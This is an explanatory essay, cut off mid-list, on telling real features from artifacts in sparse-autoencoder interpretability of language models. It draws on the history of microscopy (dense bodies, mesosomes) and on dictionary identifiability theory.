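# Telling real features from instrument artifacts in dictionary learning

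## What a sparse autoencoder reports and what could be real about it

Dictionary learning is a family of statistical methods that represent each item in a dataset as a sum of a few elements from a much larger learned set, called the dictionary. In the 1990s vision scientists applied it to natural images and found that the elements matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Since about 2023 it has been widely used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. The SAE returns thousands or millions of candidate components, many of which look meaningful. For example, one responds to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. It is much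 harder to tell whether such a component reflects something in the larger network or is an artifact of the SAE.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At any layer, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, called the activation. The activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the whole list.

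A single number, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### More features than dimensions

One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks do this when the features are rare. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always on, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time,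 the network kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was off 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity. It is the dot product of two directions (matching entries multiplied together and summed) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) packed 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions, and the absolute cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour still averaged only about 0.15.

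Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons with mixed responses do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with mixed responses even though the network has no superposition.

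### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has a single hidden layer, whose units bear the name latents. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every latent:

z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

Each row of the matrix W is a pattern, and the latent's raw score is the dot product of that pattern with the activation, after subtraction of a constant vector c. The vector b adds an offset to each score, and the function ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain on:

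x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here the unit vectors d₁ to dₘ are the directions of the m latents, and together they make up the dictionary. There are normally many more latents than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons and trained on 8 billion activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) went up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

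Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so as to make the following loss small, on average over all the activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity term, here an L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths and multiplies the sum by λ, so every firing increases the loss. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise an SAE could halve every strength and double every direction, which would reduce the penalty without turning off any latents.

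Two figures measure how well an SAE meets these aims. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Neither measures whether the latents match real features of the network. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent at every point of the space, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The loss doesn't depend on what the latents mean or on how the network later uses the activation. An SAE also returns a dictionary whatever its input. If some of the network's features are not directions (and there is good evidence that some are not), the SAE will still approximate them with directions.

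### Three features in a plane

A case small enough to do by hand shows how the encoder can pull apart features that share dimensions. Take three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose only one feature is active at a time, with strength 1, and the encoder uses the same three directions as its patterns, with b and c at zero. If the first feature is on, the activation is d₁. Its dot products with the three patterns are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder outputs exactly d₁. By symmetry, the same happens for the other two features. Two numbers can therefore represent these three features without error, because the interference between the features is negative and the threshold at zero removes it.

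This depends on sparsity. Switch on the first two features together and the activation is d₁ + d₂, which is the exact opposite of d₃. The dot products are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two latents fire, but at half strength, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. With all three features on at once the activation is zero, and nothing is left to decode. (The example also takes the right dictionary as given; whether the data would have singled it out is a separate question.)

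The L1 penalty introduces an error even in the easy case. With one feature on, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's strength, and it is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. For λ = 0.2, the latent's strength is 0.9 when the true value is 1. Later designs try to avoid this shrinkage. The problem is worse in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, where neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is on, its dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so a plain ReLU leaves two false activations. An offset of −0.31 would remove them but would also reduce the true activation to 0.69.

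Most of the SAE designs in use are different answers to this trade-off:

- A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty is the original design, with the shrinkage just described.
- A TopK SAE has no penalty; it keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the others to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE spreads the same budget over a whole batch of inputs, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw it use a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.
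- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes any score above it at full strength (in the pentagon, a threshold of 0.4 would return exactly 1).
- A Matryoshka SAE must also rebuild the activation from the first few latents alone, then from a larger group, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 design now serves mainly as a baseline. Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU instead.

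### From a latent to a label

For each input, an SAE outputs a short list of latents and their strengths. To work out what a latent means, a researcher then collects the passages on which it fires most strongly, called its top-activating examples, and looks for what they have in common. When there are millions of latents, another language model usually does this. It writes a description from some passages, uses the description to predict the latent's firing on others, and is scored on how well its predictions match the actual firing. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) observe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that these labels are based only on the text that activates a latent, not on any influence the latent has on the network's behaviour.

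The labels can be wrong even as summaries of when a latent fires. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" still scored highly because the scoring method gave too little weight to false alarms. Top examples also leave out weak firings. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text of Bricken and colleagues and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent fires, but that share falls from 98% where the latent fires strongly to 25% where it barely fires.

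Much of the literature calls the latent itself a "feature", which assumes that it reveals a real property of the network. It is better to use "latent" for the unit of the SAE, with its direction and firing pattern, and "feature" for the property of the network that the latent is supposed to reveal.

### Four readings of one latent

Suppose a latent's twenty strongest activations all fall inside cooking recipes, on words like "simmer", "tablespoon" and "preheat", and a researcher labels it "recipes". At least four quite different situations could produce those twenty passages, so the passages alone don't show that the latent reveals a feature.

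The latent may be an artifact, a product of the SAE or its settings. The SAE has to represent all the activations with a limited number of directions, only a few of which can fire on each input. It must therefore divide the activations somehow, and one of the resulting groups may happen to have recipes as its strongest examples. In that case, the same latent also fires more weakly on drug dosages and furniture instructions, and nothing in the network corresponds to the grouping. A plausible label is weak evidence that a latent is real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of their SAEs at or near random values throughout training, and these SAEs still scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones.

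The latent may instead reflect a regularity of the text that almost any processing would preserve. Recipes, for example, have an unusual vocabulary. If a network gave every word an arbitrary activation and then mixed in a little of the neighbouring words' activations, recipe tokens would still end up close together, and an SAE could find the cluster. The latent would then track a real property of recipe writing rather than of the network. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that dictionary learning on activations mixes properties of the data with properties of the model, and that even networks with random weights yield some readable latents.

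On a stronger reading, the latent describes how this particular network organises its activations. The network has learned to place "let it simmer" and "leave the pan on a low heat" along one direction, though the phrases share no words, and to keep "simmering resentment" far from it. Counting words would not have revealed this. It remains open whether the network uses that direction to compute its output.

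The strongest claim is that the network's later computation uses the direction. If so, strengthening the direction should make "minutes" or "salt" more likely as the next word, and removing it should make those predictions worse. Bricken and colleagues tested this by setting their Arabic-script latent to zero, and the network predicted Arabic-script tokens less well. The SAE was trained only on activations, with no information about their effects on the output, so its training did not guarantee that the latent's effect would match what it fires on.

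The twenty recipe passages fit all four accounts equally well. The accounts differ on things a list of top examples leaves out, such as the weak firings, how a different network behaves on the same text, and what happens when the direction is deleted.

Some of the four possibilities can also be true together. A network may well use a regularity that any processing would have preserved, such as the identity of the current word. A latent can also be partly an artifact, if its direction is at a slight angle to one that the network uses. Bricken and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why their latents made less sense when they were only weakly active.

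Researchers also disagree about what should count as a feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so the model must use the structure. Ronge and colleagues, following Freiesleben, similarly require that part of the model become active when the concept appears in the input, and that manipulating that part change the concept's role in the prediction. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Under the two stricter definitions, top-activating examples provide evidence that a candidate feature responds to a concept, but not that it has the required causal role.

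Each available check rules out some of these readings but not others. Retraining the SAE from new random starting weights can expose a latent that depended on one particular start, but a latent that reflects a regularity of the text could reappear every time. Comparison with an untrained network tests whether the latent comes from such a regularity, but not whether later layers use what the SAE found. Deleting a direction and watching the output helps test whether the network uses it, though a change in the output does not by itself make "recipes" the right label. Tests on artificial data with known answers show how often, and under which settings, SAEs in general report directions that nobody put there.

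## How scientists tell a real effect from an instrument artifact

Microscopists faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. The lenses of the time blurred the specimen and smeared its colours, and Bichat thought that each observer saw something different in the result. In the 1860s microscopists were still arguing about whether certain globules, which were in fact artifacts of the instrument, were part of living material. The philosopher Ian Hacking tells this history in "Microscopes", a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. He argues that Bichat's ban was sensible in 1800, but that by 1983 scientists had many ways of convincing themselves that what they saw was really in the specimen.

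Hacking asked in 1981 whether we see through a microscope at all. Another philosopher, Bas van Fraassen, thought we don't. Someone who sees a tree through binoculars can walk up to it, and an astronaut could in principle go and look at Jupiter's moons, but nobody can shrink to the size of a blood cell to check what the microscope showed. Users of an SAE similarly can't check its latents against a direct view of the network's features, because no such view exists.

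### Dense bodies and the argument from coincidence

Hacking's main example comes from his first experience in a laboratory. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Biologists call them dense bodies simply because they show up as dense in an electron beam. The dots moved and changed as cells developed or became diseased, so biologists guessed that they might be important, but they could also have been artifacts of the microscope.

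To find out whether the dots were real, researchers used a second microscope that works on different physics. They fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, and chose those in which the dots formed a striking arrangement. They then stained these slices for a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the specimen re-emits. Using the letters to match pictures of the same part of the cell, they found the dots in the same places. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common, so Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. His mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that dense bodies were artifacts, but he changed his mind after five minutes with the finished pictures.

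Much of the argument's strength comes from the arrangement of the dots. Suppose a slice contains ten dots, each of which could lie in any of 100 distinguishable places. If each microscope independently produced false dots in ten of those places at random, the chance that all ten places would match is about one in 17 trillion. With a single dot, the chance would be one in 100.

These odds hold only if the two sources of error are unrelated. The pathologist Hubertus Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, points out that both microscopes were used on the same blood samples. If collecting, storing or preparing the blood had created the dots, both microscopes would have shown them in the same places. The agreement therefore rules out the electron microscope as the source of the dots, but not the earlier steps. Similarly, two SAEs of different designs may find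 the same latent because they were trained on the same activations, computed from the same text.

Hacking considers agreement between microscopes good but not conclusive evidence that dense bodies exist, and he notes that they don't appear under every technique. The agreement also doesn't show what dense bodies are, and he thinks biologists need biochemistry to find that out. Likewise, finding the same direction in a network with several methods is a reason to believe the direction is real, but a much weaker reason to believe that "recipes" is the right label for it.

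The metal grid provides a second argument. Its makers draw it large in pen and ink, letter the squares, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the original letters, and people know it ought to because they made the grid that way. The equivalent for an SAE is a planted feature, which experimenters build into the data or the network so that they know the right answer.

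Hacking credits practice more than theory for microscopists' ability to tell real features from artifacts. By practice he means handling specimens and learning which effects to ignore. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe explained that a microscope forms its image by diffraction, the bending of light around fine detail. Earlier microscopists had the wrong theory of their instrument but were still right about much of what they saw. This is mildly encouraging for dictionary learning, whose theory is incomplete, although its users have only a few years of practice to draw on.

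### Franklin's strategies

Hacking's account needs additions when only one type of instrument is available or the object is out of reach, like a distant star. Allan Franklin lists seven in *Experimental Questions* (1993). Most of the examples below come from his later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Experiment in Physics* (1998). The last two strategies are Hacking's own.

- Calibration means testing an instrument on a known signal before trusting it on an unknown one. A new spectrometer, for example, should reproduce the familiar lines in the spectrum of hydrogen.
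- Scientists can check for artifacts that they know in advance to be present. Chemists who had to put a sample in an oil paste expected the oil's infrared spectrum on top of the sample's, and seeing it gave them confidence in the spectrometer.
- They can eliminate other sources of error. Before concluding that there were electric discharges in Saturn's rings, scientists ruled out faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and effects of the planet's surroundings.
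- The results themselves can be too orderly for a malfunction. Galileo's early telescope might have created false spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that went into eclipse and obeyed Kepler's third law.
- A well-supported theory of the phenomenon may predict the result. Two experiments put the mass of the W particle at about 81 and 80 GeV (a unit that physicists use for particle masses), and theory had predicted about 82.
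- A well-supported theory of the apparatus also helps. Astronomers trust radio telescopes partly because they understand the physics behind them.
- Statistical arguments can make chance an unlikely explanation. Particle physicists accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle only if random variation would rarely produce one so large.
- Intervention means changing the object and checking that the instrument registers the expected change. A biologist can inject fluid into a cell and watch it change shape.
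- Independent confirmation means obtaining the same result with a different kind of instrument, as with the dense bodies.

Franklin stresses that no strategy, and no fixed combination of them, guarantees a correct result. Physicists use as many as they conveniently can.

Franklin describes a case in which the calibration check failed at first. The physicist Morpurgo was looking for free quarks, which would carry one third or two thirds of an electron's charge. His apparatus initially gave a continuous spread of charges. Physicists had known for decades that whole-number charges vastly outnumber any fractional ones, so something was wrong with the apparatus. After Morpurgo moved two of its plates further apart, it gave only whole-number charges, and he reported that he had found no quarks. Franklin argues that Morpurgo could trust the apparatus because it had passed this check, regardless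 of the theoretical analysis of it.

That seems right as far as it goes, but the check was on whole-number charges and the search was for fractional ones. Strictly, it didn't show that the apparatus would have registered a quark. An SAE that recovers easy planted features may also miss harder ones. (The sociologist Harry Collins raises a more general objection, the experimenters' regress: scientists need a good instrument to get the right result, and need the right result to know that the instrument is good.)

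The statistical strategy matters more when there are many places to look. Particle physicists used to require a bump three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces a bump that large in a given part of a graph 0.27% of the time. They raised the requirement to four standard deviations, which lowers the rate to 0.0064%, because they were plotting so many graphs each year that some three-deviation flukes were likely. Similarly, if a researcher tests all 16,384 latents in a dictionary for a property that none of them has, about 44 will pass the three-deviation threshold by chance and about one will pass the four-deviation threshold. A striking latent found by searching a large dictionary is therefore weaker evidence than one chosen in advance.

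### The mesosome

For many years biologists believed in a part of the bacterial cell that does not exist. In electron micrographs of certain bacteria, the cell membrane appeared to fold inwards and form a bag of small sacs, tubes and layers. George Chapman and James Hillier first saw these structures in 1953 and called them "peripheral bodies", according to WordDisk's *Mesosome*. They came to be called mesosomes, and biologists took them for organelles, working parts of the cell like the nucleus in higher organisms. In the 1960s they proposed several functions for them. A microscopist recalls in *The Bacterial Nucleoid* that in thin slices of *Bacillus subtilis*, mesosomes often touched the region that holds the DNA. This fitted a model of the time for how bacteria separate their copied DNA, in which the DNA is attached to the membrane.

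Bacteria are too small for a light microscope to settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains that an electron microscope requires the specimen to sit in a vacuum, and that its beam penetrates only very thin material. Microscopists therefore usually fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide, embedded them in resin and cut them into thin slices. Anyone who followed this procedure could see mesosomes, and they appeared under a variety of conditions, but they were artifacts.

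Russell Steere had already introduced an alternative in 1957. In his method, freeze-fracture, the microscopist freezes the specimen, breaks it open and makes a metal replica of the exposed surface. *The invention of freeze fracture EM* quotes Steere as writing that if the method did produce artifacts, "they should at least differ from those resulting from chemical fixation".

Around 1967, Nanne Nanninga began freeze-fracturing *Bacillus subtilis* in Amsterdam and eventually concluded that the frozen cells had no mesosomes. Mesosomes did appear when the cells were fixed with osmium tetroxide before freezing. Both groups of cells were frozen and fractured, so the fixative was the most likely cause. In *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, Nanninga remembers that conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Nanninga's 1971 paper ended by advising only "some care"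 in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed material, which was milder than Nanninga's real opinion.

Other microscopists began to report cells without mesosomes, and further experiments showed that the fixatives directly damage membranes. Biochemists had failed to isolate mesosomes or link them to any particular function. By the mid-1980s microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were artifacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on biology dates the belief in mesosomes from about 1960 to 1983, but other accounts put its end in the late 1970s.

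Although mesosomes are artifacts, how often they appear depends on the state of the cell. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, researchers grew *Bacillus subtilis* with and without diaphorin, a compound that harms it. Mesosome-like structures were common in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the untreated ones. Antibiotics often have the same effect, which suggests that these drugs alter the membrane in ways that show up after fixation. Similarly, a latent's firing might vary with something real even if nothing in the network matches the latent's direction.

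### What ended the belief

Historians and philosophers disagree about what lessons to draw from the case. Much of the dispute is about robustness, which here means agreement between results from different methods.

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed in the case of mesosomes. *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994) summarises his case and answers it. In Culp's summary, microscopists spent 15 years taking results from a variety of preparation techniques as support for mesosomes, then decided that those same techniques had created them. Rasmussen also emphasises that standards of evidence kept shifting and that research groups negotiated over their results. He is right that agreement misled competent scientists for a long time. But the agreement was largely among variants of chemical fixation, which shared the step that caused the error, so the case is weak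 evidence against relying on agreement between methods that share less.

Culp defends robustness by treating it as a matter of degree. On Culp's account, the evidence for mesosomes rested mainly on chemical fixation and stopped growing, while the evidence against them came to include both freeze-fracture and biochemistry. This describes the final state of the evidence well, but it is less helpful for the earlier years when results conflicted, because nobody has a way to measure which of two bodies of evidence is more robust. The methods also didn't divide neatly between the two sides. In 1968, Remsen and Nanninga separately published papers on the structure of mesosomes in cells prepared by freeze-etching, a technique closely related to freeze-fracture.

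Robert Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubts that robustness matters much. He argues that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", in which scientists trust a result as far as they have reason to trust the process that produced it. The microbiologists stopped trusting chemical fixation when experiments showed that it damaged membranes. The philosopher Marcel Weber takes a similar view and calls this ordinary causal reasoning. Nanninga's comparison strongly supports this reading. A disagreement between two methods shows only that at least one is wrong, but seeing mesosomes appear when osmium tetroxide is added indicates which one.

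Nederbragt makes the good objection that microscopists had no reason to re-examine their fixatives until someone doubted that mesosomes were real. The publications Hudson relies on came after those doubts arose, so disagreement between methods still helped prompt the re-examination.

Hudson later went further and argued in a book, *Seeing Things*, that scientists should rely on their most reliable method and can safely ignore the others. Jacob Stegenga's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a counterexample. If one small randomised trial found that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less reliable kind found that it increases the risk by 1%, doctors would be foolish to ignore the ten studies.

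The review also defends the philosopher Elliott Sober's probabilistic argument for robustness. For example, suppose a method gives a positive result 90% of the time when a structure is real and 10% of the time when it is not. One positive result multiplies the odds that the structure is real by nine. A second positive result from an equally good method with unrelated errors brings the factor to 81. If the second method makes exactly the same errors as the first, the factor stays at nine. Years of micrographs from similarly fixed cells could therefore add much less support than one would expect from their number.

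Nederbragt ranks strategies by how much of the method they change. Scientists can repeat an experiment and check each step. They can change part of the method, as when they freeze cells instead of fixing them but keep the electron microscope. Or they can reach the same conclusion by methods that differ in theory and technique, such as electron microscopy and biochemistry. He calls this multiple derivability, also known as triangulation, and considers it the strongest of the three. He thinks scientists stopped believing the mesosome was real because neither freezing nor biochemistry supported it.

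The grading is useful, but biochemistry probably deserves less credit for the outcome. Nederbragt himself says the biochemists were studying what mesosomes did and had no interest in whether they were artifacts. Failing to find a function is weak evidence against a structure, since it may have a function nobody has thought to test for. The osmium experiment provided more direct evidence.

Microscopists had reason to suspect the fixative because fixed and frozen cells looked different, and they tested this by adding the fixative to cells before freezing them. A researcher who doubts a latent can do much the same by looking for a setting that makes it disappear, then changing only that setting back to see whether the latent returns.

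### The strategies applied to an SAE

The table lists Franklin's and Hacking's strategies with a corresponding check for each, and adds repetition from Nederbragt's scheme. Some matches are closer than others. For instance, physicists had a detailed theory of the W particle before they measured its mass, but there is no comparable theory of what a language model's features should be. A null control, in the third row, runs the same procedure where the structure being sought is absent, to see what results it still produces.

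| Strategy | Check on an SAE | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Plant known features in artificial data or in a network, then count how many the SAE recovers | Real networks may have kinds of features that nobody planted |
| Reproducing known artifacts | Create conditions that should mislead the SAE, such as two features that always occur together, and check that the expected error appears | The SAE may also make errors that nobody predicted |
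| Eliminating other sources of error | Vary the dictionary size and sparsity one at a time, and run null controls on networks with random weights | An untested setting may be responsible |
| Arguing from the results themselves | Look for order among the latents that the SAE's training would not impose | The order may come from the text |
| Theory of the phenomenon | Compare the latents with what superposition predicts | Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis |
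| Theory of the apparatus | Work out when the data and the training objective single out one dictionary, a condition called identifiability | Real activations may not meet the requirements |
| Statistics | Compare a latent's score with scores from random dictionaries, allowing for the number of latents examined | A regularity of the text can also beat chance |
| Intervention | Strengthen or delete the latent's direction and check that the output changes as the label predicts | The label may still be too broad or too narrow |
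| Independent confirmation | Look for the same feature with methods other than dictionary learning | The methods may share a source of error, such as the choice of text |
| Repetition | Retrain the SAE with new seeds, the numbers that fix its random starting weights, and count how often the latent returns | An artifact can return every time, as mesosomes did |

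## When the data single out one dictionary

One of Franklin's strategies is to rely on a well-supported theory of the apparatus. For an SAE, such a theory must establish whether the data and the training objective have one best dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions, or many equally good ones. If there are many, which one a researcher gets depends on the random starting weights. A latent that disappears after retraining might then belong to one of several valid descriptions of the same activations, and more data would not bring it back.

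### Turning the axes

An SAE has to infer both the directions and their strengths from the activations, which are the product of the two. A product can be factored in more than one way, as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Suppose the activations X equal DZ, with the directions in D and the strengths in Z. Then X also equals (DR)(R⁻¹Z) for any invertible matrix R. The directions in DR are mixtures of the original ones, and they reproduce every activation exactly. Some choices of R only reorder or rescale the directions, which is harmless, but most, including rotations, give directions with different meanings.

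Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. In a simple example, each activation has two numbers and is described by two perpendicular directions, whose strengths can be positive or negative. The L1 penalty for a point is the sum of its strengths, ignoring signs. On the horizontal and vertical axes, the point (1, 0) has strengths 1 and 0, so its penalty is 1. Axes turned by 45 degrees still reconstruct the point perfectly, but both strengths have size 0.71, so the penalty is 1.41. Axes turned by an angle θ give a penalty of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is lowest when θ is zero or a multiple of 90 degrees. If all the data lie along the horizontal and vertical axes, the data single out those axes because they give the lowest penalty for every point.

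If the points are spread evenly around a unit circle, turning the axes raises the L1 penalty for some points and lowers it for others, but the average is 4/π, about 1.27, at every angle. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor any pair of axes over another, however many points there are.

Most data will fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the two strengths is nonzero 70% of the time, independently of the other, and follows a bell curve when it is. Both are nonzero for 49% of the points, which form a round cloud and give the same average value of the objective at every angle. Another 9% are at zero. The remaining 42% lie on one of the axes, and they alone determine which directions minimize the objective. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, plotted the objective for 1,000 points of this kind, with two directions that were almost perpendicular. The only two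 minima were at the true pair of directions and the same pair in the opposite order.

### The classical recovery conditions

Gribonval and Schnass also proved a result for higher dimensions, assuming noise-free data and a dictionary with exactly as many directions as the activations have dimensions. If the strengths follow the same random pattern, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum of the L1 cost, meaning any small change to its directions increases the cost. The number of samples needed grows only a little faster than the number of directions.

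The directions must not overlap too much. With plenty of data, the square root of the sum of a direction's squared cosine similarities with all the others has to be below 1 − p for every direction, where p is the chance that a given strength is nonzero. Features that are on more often therefore need directions that are closer to perpendicular.

An SAE's dictionary can't meet this condition as it stands. With eight times as many directions as dimensions, the squared similarities between one direction and all the others add up to at least 7 on average. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. But a local result doesn't rule out other minima where training could end up instead.

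Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved the stronger result that any equally sparse factorization must be the true one, up to order and scale. This again assumes noise-free data and equal numbers of directions and dimensions. The proof relies on each direction's pattern of strengths across all the samples. If one direction is active on 1% of samples and another on a mostly different 1%, a mixture of the two patterns is nonzero on nearly 2%, so the true patterns are the sparsest ones available.

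Singling out one dictionary of n directions takes a number of samples proportional to n log n. An older argument required enough samples for every possible combination of active directions. With 100 directions and five active at a time, that is more than 450 million samples, whereas n log n is about 460, which must still be multiplied by a constant.

A unique answer can still be hard to find. Spielman and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm, but they could guarantee its success only with more samples than uniqueness requires and with at most on the order of √n directions active at once. They also showed that algorithms of this style fail when many more directions are active, even though the factorization can still be unique. Training an SAE is also a search with no guarantee of finding the best dictionary, so two SAEs may disagree even where the data allow only one answer.

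### More directions than dimensions

Under superposition, a single activation can have several sparse descriptions even when the dictionary is known. For example, a dictionary might contain three unit vectors in a plane, pointing east, north and north-east. The point (1, ½) is one unit east plus half a unit north, but also half a unit east plus 0.71 units north-east. A TopK SAE with k = 2 could use either description with zero reconstruction error. An L1 penalty would favor the second, because its strengths add up to 1.21 rather than 1.5.

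In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Finding the same directions twice therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents fire on the same text.

They also proved that two SAEs will have nearly the same directions and strengths if several conditions hold:

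- Both SAEs reconstruct the activations with little error.
- The latents active on any two inputs are, taken together, close to perpendicular, so that the length of any combination of them roughly matches the length of its list of strengths.
- Latents appear in varied combinations, with no two always firing together.
- The strengths within each combination vary enough.

The condition on directions is useful because a researcher can measure it on a trained SAE. The requirement of low error is harder to meet on real activations. The theory also doesn't fully match the usual encoder, which computes all its strengths in one step. An encoder that refined its strengths over five steps made separate training runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data, but it made them agree less on a real language model, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

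Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, were more pessimistic, concluding that SAEs generally recover all the features only when the features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, one feature has a dimension to itself, while two others share a dimension and point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Because the opposing features mostly cancel, even an SAE with exactly the right directions outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This cancellation doesn't happen if features are so rare that two are almost never on together. In that limit, an SAE with exactly as many latents as features has a unique best solution, which is the true one.

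The SAE may not be at fault in this example. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions give the same activation as strengths of 0.2 and 0. No method could distinguish the two cases from that activation alone, and neither could the network's later layers if they received nothing else.

The assumptions are also restrictive. Cui and colleagues require that no two features have a positive cosine similarity, but a space has room for at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used eight times as many latents as dimensions. Because the analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty, a single extra latent can also make the solution non-unique. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, an SAE with four latents pointing right, left, up and down would reconstruct every single-feature input exactly, just as the three true directions do.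 An L1 penalty would restore the preference for the true directions, because it would be 1 for each feature on those directions but 1.37 for two of the features on the other four latents.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved a more favourable result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They allow any number of features and count a dictionary as identifiable even if another valid dictionary splits its features into pieces, provided the pieces recombine into the originals. Under this definition, the data determine the features if each input contains only a few, each feature is reasonably strong when present, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and no two occur together too often.

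The limit on co-occurrence is strict. Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. For 16,384 features, that means far below 0.8%. A recipe feature and a feature for commands such as "stir" and "add" would surely exceed it. The limit also seems to matter in practice, since in a simulation with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or about 6%.

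Chen and colleagues then proved that a particular training algorithm finds all the features. Their method, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's offset so that it fires on a chosen share of the inputs. The proof needs several more assumptions:

- The feature directions are random.
- All the features are about equally common.
- The offset is the same for all latents and stays fixed at a suitable value.
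- The SAE's output is so small that its latents learn independently of one another.
- The SAE is very wide.

With three equally strong features per input and latents that fire on 1% of inputs, the required width is about a million latents per feature. A few per feature were enough in simulations where the latents did influence one another, so the bound is probably far higher than necessary. But the proof covers only the simplified algorithm on artificial data, not the version Chen and colleagues ran on a language model.

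Another theorem concerns the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly measured how much data SAEs need, but they also proved that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data eventually learns the same directions as one trained on all of it. They made four assumptions:

1. Both SAEs have the same design, preprocessing and objective.
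2. As the data grow, the loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole population of activations.
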